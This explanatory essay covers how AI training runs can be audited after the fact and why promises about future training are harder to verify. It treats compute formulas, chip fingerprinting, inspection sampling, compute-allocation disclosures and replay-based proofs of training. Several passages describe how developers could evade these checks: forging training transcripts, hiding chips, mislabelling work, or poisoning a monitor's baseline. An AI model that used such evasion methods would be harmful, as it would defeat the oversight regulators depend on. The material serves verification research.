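# Auditing past AI training and binding future AI development: why the first is easier

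## What can be checked about finished training and what can only be promised

When a company or government that builds advanced AI describes training it has finished, an outsider can test the description against the model and whatever records survive. A statement about training it has not yet started is a promise, and there is nothing to test it against when it is made. AI governance needs both kinds of statement. A regulator may want to know how a company made the model it now sells, and two rival states that agree to slow AI development will each want assurance that the other has done so. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same.

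### What goes into a training run

A training run is the whole computation that uses data to produce or change an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. At each step, the computer runs a batch of data through the model, measures how far the output is from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. For a language model, the data is mostly text split into short pieces called tokens, and the target is the next token. After trillions of tokens, the model works, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it.

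A training run needs specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and the electricity to power and cool them. It also needs data, and the code and settings that determine how the weights change.

Most developers of leading models keep the details of training private, so the clearest information comes from Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The larger of the first two models has 70 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, excluding failures and downtime. With the early problems fixed, the team thinks it could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, using about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the computation.

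A finished model is often the product of several training runs in a row. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apertus team made its next version by training the old weights further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model. Shorter stages then taught the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and prefer some answers to others. A full account of how the new model was made therefore has to cover the old one too. This history is called provenance, and it includes a model's data, its training and any earlier model behind it.

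### How much computation a run takes

Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Four quantities fix the total:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, U is the share of that peak achieved in practice, and L is the length of the run in seconds. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies work out whether a model crosses a compute threshold in the European Union's AI rules. U is always well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. For large runs, it is typically between 30% and 50%, according to *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI.

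Take 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (close to that of Nvidia's widely used H100), achieving 40% of peak for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

If the chips achieved 30% of peak, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26, and at 50% about 1.9 × 10^26. So an outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the efficiency can still estimate the total to within a factor of two.

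That is a frontier-sized run, though not an extreme one. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, reaching 10^26 would take about 400 million years (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026).

Training compute can also be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, that gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the team's own more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. Since the hardware method uses chips and time, while this one uses the model and its data, a developer who lies about one set of facts has to adjust the other to match.

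Auditors can also look at electricity use. Epoch AI estimates peak power by multiplying the chips' power draw by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. At 700 watts a chip, the 50,000-chip example comes to about 69 megawatts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* singles out compute as a promising thing to verify because large clusters of chips are easier to detect and count than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy.

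The formula doesn't specify which calculations count as part of a model's training, so a convention is needed. The European Commission counts the compute that went into any earlier weights a model starts from, so the total for Apertus 1.5 includes its predecessor's compute. It also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. It allows developers' estimates to be off by up to 30%. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. A true and complete account of one released model can therefore cover only a small part of the computation a company's chips did that year.

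### What a run leaves behind

The main product of training is the final weights. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. The system logs speed, errors and which machines were busy. The data and code normally survive too. Together, the data, code, settings and checkpoints make up a training transcript, which somebody else could use to repeat all or part of the run.

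Apertus shows how complete such a record can be. Xu and colleagues released the final weights, major intermediate checkpoints, a separate checkpoint for each later stage of training, the training code and the steps for preparing the data. Their stated aim was to let outsiders retrace every stage. Almost no leading commercial developer publishes anything comparable. Those companies hold the same kinds of material, but an auditor would need permission or legal power to see it.

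A verifier who wants to know a model's training history needs the training records as well as the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to another party.

### The prover and the verifier

This field borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover makes a claim about its AI work and tries to show that it is true, and the verifier checks the claim. The prover may be a company, and the verifier a regulator or an auditor the company has hired. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand information from a developer and run its own evaluations of a model. In an international agreement, both may be states. Each government then answers for the companies on its territory and usually acts as both prover and verifier.

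Baker and colleagues describe verification as a cycle. The prover declares what computing hardware it has and what it used it for. The verifier checks the declaration at agreed intervals, and any problem may then go to whoever enforces the rules. The prover has good reason to want the check narrow, since its weights and code are valuable secrets. Much of the technical work in the field goes into tests that show the verifier whether the declaration is accurate while revealing little else.

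### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 50,000 chips from January to March 2026, using a listed set of data. A verifier can compare the model with the declaration, for instance by repeating part of the computation and checking whether the result matches a saved checkpoint. Baker and colleagues note that the declaration may be false, or it may be honest but describe something the rules forbid, such as training on prohibited biological data.

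**"We trained nothing else."** The same company adds that model A was its only large training run of 2026. This is a claim that the declaration is complete, so the verifier has no object to examine. It has to rule out a second run both on the chips it knows about and on chips it has never heard of. A second run could take only days. The 50,000 chips in the example could repeat the main computation behind the first large Apertus model in about four days. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026), and at the same efficiency it could finish the 90-day example in about three days. The claim also needs a lower limit on size. Baker and colleagues confine theirs to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checks that rely on sampling struggle to tell small violations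 from noise.

In December 2026 the company promises that it will carry out no training run above 10^26 FLOP during 2027. There is not yet any model, log or electricity bill from 2027 to check. An outsider can use the company's plans, hardware and past conduct to forecast how likely it is to keep its word. But the company's interests may change before the promise falls due, a difficulty that economists and political scientists call the commitment problem.

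Retrospective verification checks claims about the past, such as how a company trained model A or whether it had other projects. A prospective commitment is a promise about future training. It is a mistake to treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. An audit can confirm model A's history without showing whether the company had a second project in another building. Even a perfect audit of everything the company did in 2026 cannot show what it will do in 2027.

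### Pauses, thresholds and conditional pledges

Promises about future training use a few standard parts. A pause is a promise to stop training or deploying a class of models for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a rule or pledge begins to apply, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A conditional pledge binds only if something happens, such as a model crossing a threshold or rivals making the same promise.

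A developer might pledge to pause if its next model crosses a capability threshold, provided that its main competitors pause too. Anyone checking whether the developer has kept this promise must first find out whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the competitors have paused.

### Every check looks backwards

An auditor who re-runs part of a computation learns what some chips did in the past, and a power meter measures electricity already used. Continuous monitoring usefully cuts the delay to seconds, but it still measures what has already happened.

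This holds even for checks that researchers have designed for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to stop the most dangerous AI development, lists several in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Data centres could log what their chips do for later auditing. Inspectors could re-run a fraction of that work on hardware both sides trust, or infer the type of work from power draw and network traffic. All of these give evidence of what the chips have done. Baker and colleagues include a halt among the rules a verifier might check, but the sign of a breach they describe is a new, more capable model with a suspect training history, which a verifier could see only after the model exists.

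A promise therefore becomes testable only as the period it covers passes. An auditor of the company that promised no training runs above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 has nothing to check on 1 January. On 1 July the auditor can check whether the company carried out such a run in the first half of the year, but must still take the company's word for the second half. When the year is over, the promise has become a claim about the past: "we trained no such model in 2027." This is a claim of completeness, which is hard to verify because it requires showing that something did not happen.

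Auditing past training is easier than binding future training, but the parties to a pause most want to know whether the others will keep it, and they want to know before they give anything up themselves. No audit can show that in advance. A later audit could show whether the others kept the pause, but it would have to rule out hidden training runs, which is much harder than confirming how a company trained a model it has already disclosed.

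Inspectors can also check the current state of a data centre. They might confirm that, on the day of their visit, it has no power or its chips carry a lock that blocks large training runs. How confident they can be that this will still be true a month later depends on how long it would take to restore the power or break the lock, and on whether anyone outside would notice.

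## Records of how computing power was used

An inspector visiting a data centre can see what its chips are doing that day, but needs a record to learn what they did over the previous months, ideally one that the owner could not have made up afterwards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed getting that record from the chips themselves. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.) Shavit's design left several problems open, but many of its ideas reappear in later proposals for auditing compute.

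Shavit considers a developer who would gain from breaking a rule about training but will break it only if nobody can tell. Such a developer lets inspectors in, because refusing them would look like an admission of guilt.

### Fingerprints from the chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights and updates it at every step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) occasionally pauses the chip briefly and copies the piece of the weights in its memory. Shavit assumes about one copy every ten days in the worked figures. The timing has to be random, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a copy.

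The copy of the weights goes into the developer's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of it, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the weights changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second set of weights with the same hash. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it straight to a server the inspectors trust. The inspectors then have evidence about the weights without having seen them.

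Inspectors can't learn anything about a model from a hash alone, so the developer has to produce the matching weights and the training transcript that led to them. The data, the settings and the order of the steps determine the weights almost exactly, so an invented transcript should fail to reproduce them. Inspectors would test this by replaying parts of the training on machines both sides trust. If the transcript passes, they can use it to work out how much compute the run used and what data went into it. The developer needs transcripts for small runs too, because without one, an inspector who finds a piece of some model's weights can't tell whether the model was small or enormous.

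The inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, which confirms that the developer hasn't secretly sold it, and compare the hashes stored on the chip with those the developer reported. They also look for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its security features, but Shavit argues that most ways of doing so leave damage an inspector would notice. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its building could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

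### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share f of the listed chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors examine n chips picked at random. Each pick misses the run with probability 1 − f, so all n picks miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching it is therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% and n is 300, the probability that all 300 picks miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors catch the run about 95% of the time. The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 inspections work about as well for an owner of two million chips as for an owner of 50,000, provided that 1% of the chips took part in both cases. If only 0.1% of the chips took part, 300 inspections catch the run about 26% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

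This simple version assumes that every chip in the run holds evidence of it, but Shavit's formula also allows for chips that happened not to save a copy during the run. If a chip saves r copies a day on average, the probability that it saves at least one during a run of T days is 1 − e^(−rT). At one copy every ten days, 95% of the chips in a 30-day run save at least one copy, which lowers the detection rate in the first example only from 95% to 94%. The firmware therefore needs to interrupt each chip only a few times a month.

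If a rule limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, a copy of the model saved before the run reached 10^26 doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, since the incriminating copies come from the second half. Inspectors who want to catch a run before it crosses the limit can set a lower target and inspect continuously.

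Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Catching a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year, so the scheme is practical only for very large runs. Shavit also estimates that a worldwide system would need about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. More chips, or faster ones, would require more inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

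Several owners could also lend a few chips each to one forbidden run, so that f is tiny at every site. Shavit proposes sampling all owners as a single pool, which would require many more inspections. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, studies a related tactic, in which a developer splits or alters its workloads to avoid regulation. Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that cloud companies could detect this with capabilities the companies can realistically be expected to have.

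The list of chips matters more than any of these refinements. If a forbidden run used only chips missing from the list, f is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many chips the inspectors check. Shavit therefore wants a directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with circuits fine enough for efficient training, and governments could track each chip from there to its buyer. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features.

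Some listed chips would also have to be exempt from logging. The same hardware runs climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware cannot easily distinguish such jobs from training. Shavit accepts that the guarantee then covers only the chips the owner lets inspectors monitor.

### Accounting for all the compute

Shavit's inspectors look for traces of a forbidden run, whereas Baker and colleagues propose a method they call compute accounting. A verifier estimates how much computation a developer's known chips performed, then subtracts every declared use that it has confirmed and found to comply with the rules. If almost nothing is left over, those chips cannot have carried out a large undeclared run. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for compute rather than electricity because electricity has too many other uses.

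Over 90 days, the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example provides 108 million chip-hours. Suppose electricity meters on the servers show the chips were busy throughout, and the developer declares a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which the verifier confirms. At 40% of peak speed, each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the declared run accounts for about 83 million chip-hours. The other 25 million would have been enough for another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to say what they were for.

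The weak point is the assumption that the code ran at 40% of peak. An honest developer whose code ran at 31% would have needed all 108 million chip-hours for the declared run, and would show the same gap. A developer whose code ran faster than the verifier assumed would have spare chip-hours that didn't appear in the accounts. Baker and colleagues note that efficiency can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. They suggest that the verifier assume the declared work ran efficiently, which makes undeclared work harder to hide but produces more false alarms.

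Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to check the declared work. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, memory traffic and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The verifier could instead compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce.

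Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this last idea. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training a model, or running one for users (inference). The sensor sat outside the chip and did not rely on its software. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference on the same chip, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

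The monitor also raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a tiny sample, but if the rate held for every chip in a 50,000-chip cluster, inspectors would face more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals across many chips before acting on them. The test also assumed that all training was forbidden. Monitoring a company that may legitimately train some models would require distinguishing the training it declared from any other training.

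Baker and colleagues conclude that outside sensors are best suited to rules that still work if some compute use goes undeclared. Allowing undeclared use becomes riskier over time, since developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of AI ability.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, proposed that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among different kinds of work and have outside auditors check the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Companies could begin doing this on their own. Auditors would need to confirm that the visible compute was used as the company reported and that the company had no other compute. The larger aim is "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of more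 capable AI, for instance by capping the compute that companies spend on research.

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how this might work. The company would first log every job on its chips, including the GPU-hours used, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. It would also include transcripts, except where the company has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

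The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. "Capabilities" work means anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Dean and Larsen's invented example of a finished disclosure looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
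| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

They count the 2% as capabilities work, so the headline figure is 66%.

They suggest that the company publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. A third-party auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

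Under the sampling formula, a sample of 30 descriptions would have about a 96% chance of covering some mislabelled work if such work made up 10% of the compute in that category. At 2%, the chance falls to about 45%. Even when the sample includes a mislabelled project, somebody has to recognise it from a description that the company wrote.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure comes from their reasoning, not from a trial. When the AI Futures Project republished the proposal on its blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) added that they were "not very confident in any given detail" and had published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

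Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen's example of pacing cuts capabilities work from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and an auditor who might be wrong by six percentage points could still detect a cut of that size. But the same error could hide a violation of a ban on any single large run. If 6% of the capacity of the largest known data centre went unrecorded, the missing capacity would equal 90,000 H100s, enough to finish the 90-day training run from the earlier example in 50 days.

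### When the audited company keeps the log

The company under audit writes the log and decides which entries count as capabilities research, so an auditor who sees only the log is checking the company's claims against the company's own records.

The classification problem is partly one of definition. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) warns that technical ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes that can undermine regulation. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would leave no loopholes. They reject this definition because a company should be free to use its remaining compute on safety research, and because serving customers spreads both access to AI and knowledge of what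 it can do. Their compromise is to classify doubtful cases as capabilities and ignore anything that uses very little compute. They admit that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Under their rule, honest uncertainty raises the reported share of compute used for capabilities, but an auditor still needs enough expertise and access to the code to tell when a "safety" project is really something else.

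The main way to protect the log is to make later changes detectable. If the company sends a hash of each entry to an outside server as soon as it makes the entry, the hashes will not match if it rewrites the entry months later. Shavit's chips would also wait for the server's acknowledgement before resuming work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that collects evidence through network taps, devices that copy data passing between machines. The evidence is evaluated later, in a separate step, on computers cut off from outside networks. With this design, neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

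Tamper-evident records protect a log from later editing, but they don't ensure that its entries were true when written. In Kimpson's experiment, for example, the monitor learns what permitted work looks like from a recording made while the operator is supposedly doing only permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly during declared idling, which made the mistake obvious. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss hidden training, with no false alarms to reveal the problem. Somebody other than the operator therefore has to supervise the initial recording.

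A chip inventory gives the auditor a total number of GPU-hours that the company didn't choose. A company with 50,000 chips must account for 16.8 million GPU-hours every two weeks, so leaving a job out of the log creates a gap. The company could try to fill the gap by reporting more idle time, but a power meter can show whether the chips were idle. In the example disclosure, idle chips make up 7% of the total, or about 1.2 million GPU-hours.

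But an inventory covers only the chips listed on it, and Dean and Larsen list compute outside it among the weaknesses that worry them most. Lifland points out that even if no chips are hidden, a company could do its research with another company's publicly available model, and the computation would appear in the other company's accounts under "serving customers".

Dean and Larsen also want misreporting to carry a penalty. They would have companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, and later move them into financial reports or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect much of the benefit to come from inside the company, because a chief executive and board who face liability will want to make sure the numbers are right before publishing them. Liability doesn't stop executives who are willing to lie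 or employees who hide work from their bosses. It also does little about staff who gradually learn to describe projects in ways that keep the reported share low, which Dean and Larsen note can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not misclassifying work or using outside compute, so that a company doing either would at least have made a specific false statement.

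### What exists in late 2026

Some of the hardware is already on sale. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have all introduced or announced chips with Confidential Computing, features that let a chip run an agreed program on secret data and sign a statement, called an attestation, that it did so. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used such features to run confidential safety tests on a model in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot checked a model's properties, which is a narrower task than accounting for all of a company's compute. Developers have also released a limited open-source tool for producing signed certificates of how a model was trained.

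Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues are therefore especially interested in separate devices that owners could add to existing chips, though these have problems too. The most thorough network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips, and precise power measurements might need a sensor for every chip, or millions in total.

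Progress has been faster on proving which model produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. In a compute disclosure, they could support the entries for inference by showing that the model serving customers is the one the company named. They would not show what the company's other chips were doing.

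Nobody has yet combined these pieces into a working audit of a frontier company's compute that could withstand cheating by a government. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm the sites stayed shut. Better records of what chips do would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

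## Proving how a particular model was trained

Even when a developer publishes a model with all its data and code, nobody can tell from the files alone whether that data and code produced the model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), a model's final weights depend on the random numbers drawn during training, the exact software versions and the type of chip, as well as the data, code and settings. An auditor could retrain the model from scratch to check, but this would cost as much as the original run and would probably produce different weights.

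The usual alternative is to repeat a small random sample of the training. This depends on records the developer makes during training.

### Committing to a transcript and replaying part of it

The developer divides the run into short segments and saves a checkpoint after each. Before training starts, it publishes hashes of the code, the data and the starting weights. During training, it adds hashes of the checkpoints and of the order in which the model sees the data. It can combine thousands of these hashes into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single short string remains. The developer can later reveal one item and show that it belonged to the tree without revealing the others.

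Once the hashes are public, the verifier picks segments of the training run at random. The developer supplies the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and the data used in it, and the verifier confirms that both match the hashes. The verifier then repeats the training steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment. If the developer knew in advance which segments would be chosen, it could train honestly only in those. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks the segments using a number that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to the hashes, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

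The verifier needs to check the starting weights too, because a developer could otherwise begin with a model it had already trained in secret. If the model was trained from scratch, the verifier can regenerate the random starting weights from a published seed. If it started from an older model, as Apertus 1.5 did, the verifier also needs an audit of that older model.

The sampling formula for chip inspections also applies to segments. If the developer faked 1% of the segments, replaying 300 segments has about a 95% chance of exposing the fakery, however long the run was. Suppose the developer divides the earlier 90-day run on 50,000 chips into 100,000 segments of 78 seconds each. Replaying 300 of them takes 0.3% of the original compute, or about two weeks on 1,000 chips.

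Storage is a bigger problem. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 checkpoints would fill 81 petabytes, not counting the extra numbers that the training algorithm needs to resume. Longer segments need fewer checkpoints but make each replay take more computation. With only 1,000 segments, 300 replays would repeat 30% of the run. Nguyen and colleagues limit storage by drawing the sample after each pass through the data and deleting every checkpoint they didn't draw. A developer who trains on most of the data only once could do the same every day.

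Sampling catches large lies much more reliably than small ones. A developer who falsified a single segment out of 100,000 would go undetected by 300 replays 99.7% of the time. That is a serious problem for enforcing a rule against training on a few particular documents, though it hardly matters for a rule about total compute.

### Why honest replays disagree

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the answer is 1.01.

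A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors. The order of the additions can depend on which processor finishes first, how many GPUs share the work and the design of the chip, and a different order can change the result slightly because of rounding. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences build up. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Over a short segment of training, the drift stays small, which makes replay possible.

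When a replay doesn't match, someone has to work out why. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that the cause could be cheating, an error in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If cheats can always blame a glitch, the check won't deter cheating, but an agreement that treats every glitch as a violation won't last long. The paper recommends agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations.

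Developers can avoid most mismatches by using deterministic software, which performs the additions in a fixed order. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its V4 model, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek did it to make bugs easier to find, not to satisfy an auditor. This is encouraging because it means developers have their own reasons to train in a way that others could replay.

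Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic training vary with the model and the software. *DASH* (2026) reports that a standard deterministic mode can cut throughput by up to 37.9% in one part of training. This part calculates adjustments to the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and a better schedule makes it up to 1.28 times as fast. Attention is only a share of the work, so a whole run slows down much less. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) compares training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s with and without determinism. The deterministic version was 1.6% slower when the model read 2,048 tokens at a time and 8.2% slower at 8,192. Large runs also split individual layers across several chips, and the paper's tests suggest that making this step deterministic with existing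 software could add another 6–10%.

Fixing the order of operations on one type of chip doesn't guarantee the same answer on another, and a verifier may not own the developer's chips. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes RepDL, software that fixes both the rounding and the order so that training gives identical results on different machines. Alternatively, when a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the developer can record which way it rounded and the verifier can copy that choice.

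Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *OVIG* that these techniques can raise costs or change the developer's normal training process. They prefer to let the verifier accept small differences, but a tolerance for honest error also lets some cheating go undetected.

### Forged transcripts

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, introduced replay from logged checkpoints. The verifier accepts a log if the replayed weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Shavit built the proposal for monitoring chips on this idea but added the requirement that no other valid transcript could have led to the same weights. Otherwise a developer could train on forbidden data and then present an innocent transcript for the same model.

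The original method doesn't meet that standard. Nguyen and colleagues cite later research showing that an adversary can construct a log that passes the check with less computation than honest training takes. A forger can start from the finished weights and make up a series of checkpoints leading to them from random starting weights. If the steps between checkpoints are small enough, almost any calculation falls within the check's tolerance. When Su and colleagues attacked proof-of-learning, some attacks succeeded even when the log had a checkpoint for every training step.

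Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a verifier could detect a forgery from odd patterns in the training statistics, without replaying any training. They used three small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics scored no more anomalous than honest runs on any detector, and only replay exposed them. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first did a complete training run for comparison. That would be impractical for a frontier model, but the replay itself took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

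Su and colleagues' system, OVIG, narrows the tolerance. The verifier compares gradients, the adjustments calculated at each step, because differences in the weights can hide what happened in training. It checks the whole spread of differences, since a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. To set the limits, the team ran the same training on different GPUs and measured how far honest results diverged. With settings fixed, OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. It detected every cheat the team tried, including skipped data, lower precision and an attack designed to stay just inside the limits. On Alibaba's language model Qwen3, it added 14.3% to the computation, with a checkpoint saved only every 2,000 steps.

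OVIG is for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model, so the customer chooses the data and writes the instructions. A regulator auditing a frontier developer starts out knowing neither. OVIG also needs most members of a checking committee to be honest, and it doesn't keep the data private if there is a dispute.

Publishing hashes during training would make forgery harder in all these systems. The forger would have to invent the innocent transcript during the real run, so they could not work backwards from the final weights. This would not rule out a fake that the developer planned from the beginning.

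### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most complete replay system so far, tested on language models of up to 2.02 billion parameters. A program running beside the training software signs a record of every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the data, and the state of the training algorithm. The program also replays a random 1% of the updates during training. An outside verifier then only has to check the finished record, which takes far less computing power than replaying the updates.

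Hashing billions of weights after every step would be slow, so the program first compresses each block of weights by projecting it onto a fixed set of directions, then hashes the result to produce a fingerprint. Changing only a few weights would alter the fingerprint. A cheat could try to coordinate changes to many weights so that the fingerprint stays the same, but a replay is likely to catch this. Liu and Sharma tried to break the scheme by optimising a 100-million-parameter model against its own fingerprint, and the system detected every altered model they plotted.

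Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory on the largest model. In tests where Liu and Sharma secretly swapped some of the training data, the system caught nearly every swap that, according to earlier research, was large enough to poison a model.

The weak point is that the signing program runs on the developer's computer. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or alter it unnoticed. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, their first use for it. A government with a strong interest in cheating would have a good chance of reverse-engineering the program, so two rival states shouldn't rely on it.

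### Checking what the model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that takes less computation. Language models temporarily do better on text they have just been trained on. A verifier can therefore take a checkpoint and compare its performance on the passages the transcript lists just before it with its performance on passages listed for later. If the transcript is accurate, the checkpoint should do better on the earlier passages. This method, called proof of training data, only requires running the model.

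Proof of training data is better at exposing a transcript that lists data the model never trained on than one that omits data it did train on. A model can have memorized every passage on the declared list and still have trained on others, and Liu and Sharma found that the method couldn't reliably detect this extra data. For a regulator worried about forbidden data, such omissions matter most.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

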